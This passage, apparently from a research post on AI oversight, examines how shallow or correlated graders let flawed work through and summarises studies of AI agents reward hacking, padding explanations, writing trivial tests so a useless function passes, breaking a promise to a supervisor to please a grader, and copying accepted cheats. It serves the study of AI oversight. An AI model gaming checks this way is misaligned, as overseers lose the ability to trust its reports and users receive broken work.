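| One grader that misses 70% | 140 | 760 | 16% |
| Two graders that each miss 70%, independent errors | 98 | 722 | 12% |
| Two graders that each miss 70%, identical errors | 140 | 760 | 16% |

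The shallow grader can look useful from outside. It rejects 100 outputs, and 60 of them really are flawed.

If one shallow grader misses 70 percent of flawed work, adding a second with the same miss rate reduces the joint miss rate to 49 percent if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 70 percent if their errors are identical. The joint miss rate is m² + ρm(1 − m), where m is each grader's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the two graders together still miss about 60 percent of flawed work.

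Matching the careful grader would take six independent shallow ones. Together they would also reject 26 percent of sound work, because any one of them can reject an output.

### Graders that share errors

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures a grader's usefulness by "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that were correct before grading. In the example, the careful grader gains about 17 percentage points and the shallow one gains about 4.

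In the study, 37 open models solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged their own and one another's answers. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when it judged those of related models, and largest when it judged those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

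The researchers also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose written solutions were more similar to their own. This comparison used only 12 models, the three smallest from each of four families, so the result may not hold for larger models. The correlation also doesn't prove that similarity causes the errors.

Self-checking may also add little because, by the time it finishes a solution, the model has already corrected the errors it can find. Models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 and 73 percent of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2 percent for two older families.

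Neither explanation requires the verifier to stop early. A verifier that makes the same wrong assumption as the solver can reason at length and still accept the answer. But similarity could make early stopping worse if both models treat the same parts of a task as safe to skip. Different models can share errors too, as Rao and Callison-Burch found when LLM judges repeated a decision model's confident mistakes. Using a grader from another family still seems sensible, but a developer should measure how often the two models miss the same flaws instead of assuming their errors are independent.

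### When a shallow grader supplies the reward

The arithmetic so far treats the 20 percent flaw rate as fixed. But using a grader's verdicts as the training reward can change both the rate and the kind of flaw. Suppose the grader of ten-claim reports always opens only the first two sources. Training then rewards the model for getting the first two claims right, but not for getting the other eight right. The grader will reject fewer and fewer reports, so the model will appear to improve even if the other eight claims are no more accurate.

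This is usually hard to see because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where that quality can be computed. A small program allows or blocks an action based on ten facts, such as which tool an agent wants to use. A language model has to explain the decision by citing the facts behind it. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could work out exactly which facts mattered in each case.

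A model with four billion parameters learned to pad its explanations when trained with a grader that checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, but not whether they were all relevant. In one example from late in training, it cited eight facts when only three mattered. The flawed grader's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact grader raised the true score to an average of 0.871. Training with the flawed grader produced worse results than training with the exact one in all ten replication runs, although the size of the difference varied.

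A less accurate grader did less damage. It checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, so it ranked good and bad explanations no better than chance. But it gave almost every explanation full marks, which left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps, and the true score fell only to 0.714. The harm depends on what the model can gain from the grader's missing checks as well as on the grader's error rate.

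Arunkumar and colleagues also trained against an LLM judge and found no harm, but that judge only had to identify which facts an explanation cited, and exact code did the rest of the grading.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) adds that training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Of 174,760 responses from the untrained model in that study, only 19 fell into any of 14 families of known tricks. Judging by the reports from deployed agents, unfinished work is probably much more common, so a grader that overlooks it would have many chances to reward it.

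*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak judge with a stronger one. Each judge marked a model's answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria, and its marks served as the training reward. Three frontier models then marked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three frontier models rejected.

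| Training judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

In about a third of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. A judge could make this mistake by stopping at the first sign of success or by misreading the criterion, and the study didn't vary the judges' effort.

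### Working to the expected check

During training, a model may learn to guess how a grader will check its work, as well as which answers score well. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that reason about which tests the evaluation will probably run, write a couple of easy ones themselves, and declare the task done once these pass. The agents do just enough to satisfy the grader they imagine, without tampering with the tests or exploiting a loophole.

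Fu gives an example from research at Google DeepMind. An agent has to write a function and a test for it. It writes a test that only checks whether the function returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The function passes the test but is useless.

Here the agent doing the work is satisficing, and its aspiration level is its guess about what the grader will accept. Fu reports that forcing the agent to continue, or giving it better training examples, helps a lot, and that the problem tends to get worse in larger models. Fu draws on experience with training and evaluating agents and does not report how often this happens.

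*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines a reward-seeking model as one that acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation or a monitor. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading and which a model can do out of habit, without thinking about the grader. A reward-seeking model can also try to please its grader without exploiting any flaw.

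In one case, a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Models can be suspicious of such hints, so Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) and another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

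grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions) − rate(grader prefers loops)

Each rate is how often that copy writes comprehensions instead of loops. If the first copy does so 70 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the model's response to other authorities changed much less. In a test of honesty, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had far more influence on whether it kept this promise in the late version than in the early one.

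To check the method, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These experiments tested coding style and honesty, not thoroughness, and the o3 versions were not the released model, so applying the result to early stopping is an inference. If a reward-seeking model believes that its grader opens only two of its ten cited sources, it has little reason to get the claims based on the other eight right. The grader is also a trained model, so it might check only as far as it expects someone to check its verdicts.

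### How an accepted cheat spreads

When agents can see one another's work, a false acceptance can affect more than one output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

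Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of past submissions, where an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. This grader was very shallow because it did not test how the code passed. The cheating rate was 94 percent among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record and 4 percent among those that saw only honest work.

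Some agents also started cheating without an example, seemingly because they knew how shallow the check was. Of 68 agents working alone that were told passing code would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such message.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

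Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabeled, and 82 percent did when it was labeled accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but the experiments didn't test this.

Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. It spread from one planted cheater to 11 percent of agents in the next round and 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

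The habit carried over to new problems less consistently. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

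The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Where cheating spreads like this, the loss from a missed flaw includes the damage to later work that copies it. In the stopping model, a higher loss justifies more checks before the grader accepts the work. A grader trained on isolated examples would not learn to make these extra checks, because none of its mistakes would have spread during training.

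### Will stronger graders be enough?

Some people who work on these problems expect stronger models, with more compute for each verdict, to fix most of them, while others expect the problems to persist where work is hardest to check.

OpenAI's code reviewer is good evidence for the first view. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only a few well-chosen tests. A thorough check could then take much less effort than writing the change. Because the same model writes and reviews the code, they expect it to improve at both together. The reviewer still finds useful problems in its own model's work. Developers changed their code after 46 percent of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human-written changes.

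Mahmoud and colleagues' results also fit this view, since the stronger judge kept wrong credits from increasing. Better training methods may also help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, with a modified training method, a weaker LLM judge produced the same result as a stronger judge did without it.

In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic is similarly optimistic about safety research. Leike argues that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Such a model would work at a human level, so researchers could still read and understand its work. Leike also thinks researchers can compensate for a model's poor judgment, for example by having models replicate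 the most interesting results many times.

Replication helps less if every attempt makes the same mistake. A reader replied to the essay that science corrects itself because different groups make different errors, and that a field run by one model, or a few related ones, would lose this protection. The reader added that all research involves small judgments, even about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and that there are too many to double-check.

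In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt expects developers eventually to hand nearly all safety work to AI systems, including aligning their successors and deciding strategy. By then, people would no longer be able to check the results effectively. The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect if they were good enough to make their successors more trustworthy. But judgments about whether a successor is trustworthy are very hard to check, so a system that produced convincing but careless work could pass its faults on to its successors.

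Commercial pressure may not solve this problem for work that is hard to check. Companies lose money when a coding agent leaves work unfinished, so they have good reason to fix that. But they could fix it with better data on tasks that are easy to verify, which might do little for research where experts disagree and no program can test the answer. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 45 percent chance that the problems would be virtually eliminated within a year on work like Greenblatt's own, but was less hopeful about the work that is hardest to check.

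Tests before a handover would also have limits, because developers would need evidence of good behavior on tasks they could not check, at a scale too large to run even once. Greenblatt expects the testing to be a mess if developers have only a few months for it. Still, if the first systems are good enough, Greenblatt gives them perhaps a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over other dangers.

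The two sides disagree even about code. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for today's coding agents, verifying a complex solution has become harder than producing one. This claim and OpenAI's results can both be true, because finding one bug, or one false claim among ten, is easier than establishing that there are none.

Leike concedes that Anthropic spent much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult work with no clear right answer, and made little progress, which helps Greenblatt's case. Leike's best guess is that the tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning. If that is typical of hard fuzzy tasks, more compute per verdict will help less on them than in mathematics.

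Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, frontier models preferred its answers only when they graded with the list of criteria. When they judged overall quality without the list, they preferred the original model's answers. The training had made answers more complete, but also less concise and less accurate. A perfectly diligent grader would have the same problem if its criteria left out something important.

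Researchers could test the two views on work that was hard to check when it was finished but has a known outcome now, such as research claims that other teams later tried to replicate. The outcomes would have to be newer than the graders' training data. Researchers could run several generations of graders, each with small and large budgets, on both this work and easily checked work. If the graders' ability to tell sound work from flawed work improves at a similar rate on both, that favors the optimists. If it improves only on the easily checked work, while graders approve more of the hard-to-check work without getting better at spotting its flaws, that favors Greenblatt.

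### The people above the graders

Most oversight systems still have a person at the top who approves important actions or reads the graders' reports. That person can also stop checking early, as developers may do when they rely on OpenAI's code reviewer.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that constant requests for approval lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. The paper didn't measure this, but the argument fits the evidence that people miss targets more often when they are rare. It recommends saving human attention for actions that are serious, uncertain, hard to reverse or likely to affect other people, and asking before the action happens, because approval can't stop a payment that has already gone through.

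A review of 63 public papers and documents about AI agents found that 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only 6 made clear where a person or a rule could step in, and only 4 showed that whoever checked the result was independent of the agent. Companies may have controls that they don't describe publicly, so these counts don't show how many systems lack them.

A person can reasonably check less when the AI grader is good. In the earlier example, 3 percent of the work that the careful grader accepts is flawed. Suppose each of the person's checks finds an existing flaw 30 percent of the time, and missing a flaw is 100 times as bad as having to make one check. Under the stopping rule, a check is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above 3.3 percent, so the person should accept the work without looking.

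If the grader is the shallow one, 16 percent of the accepted work is flawed, and the person should make five checks before accepting an output. But a person who believes the grader is careful will make none. Both graders return the same "accepted", so the person can't tell from a verdict which grader produced it.

Leike writes that Claude now does most of the transcript reading for Anthropic's alignment research. A person who sees only Claude's findings has to go back to the transcripts to find the problems it missed.

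A person can tell the careful grader from the shallow one by thoroughly checking a random sample of the work each accepted. They should find one or two flawed outputs among 50 that the careful grader accepted, and about eight among 50 that the shallow grader accepted. This works only if the person can recognize a flaw when they look for it, which is least likely on the work that Greenblatt worries about most.
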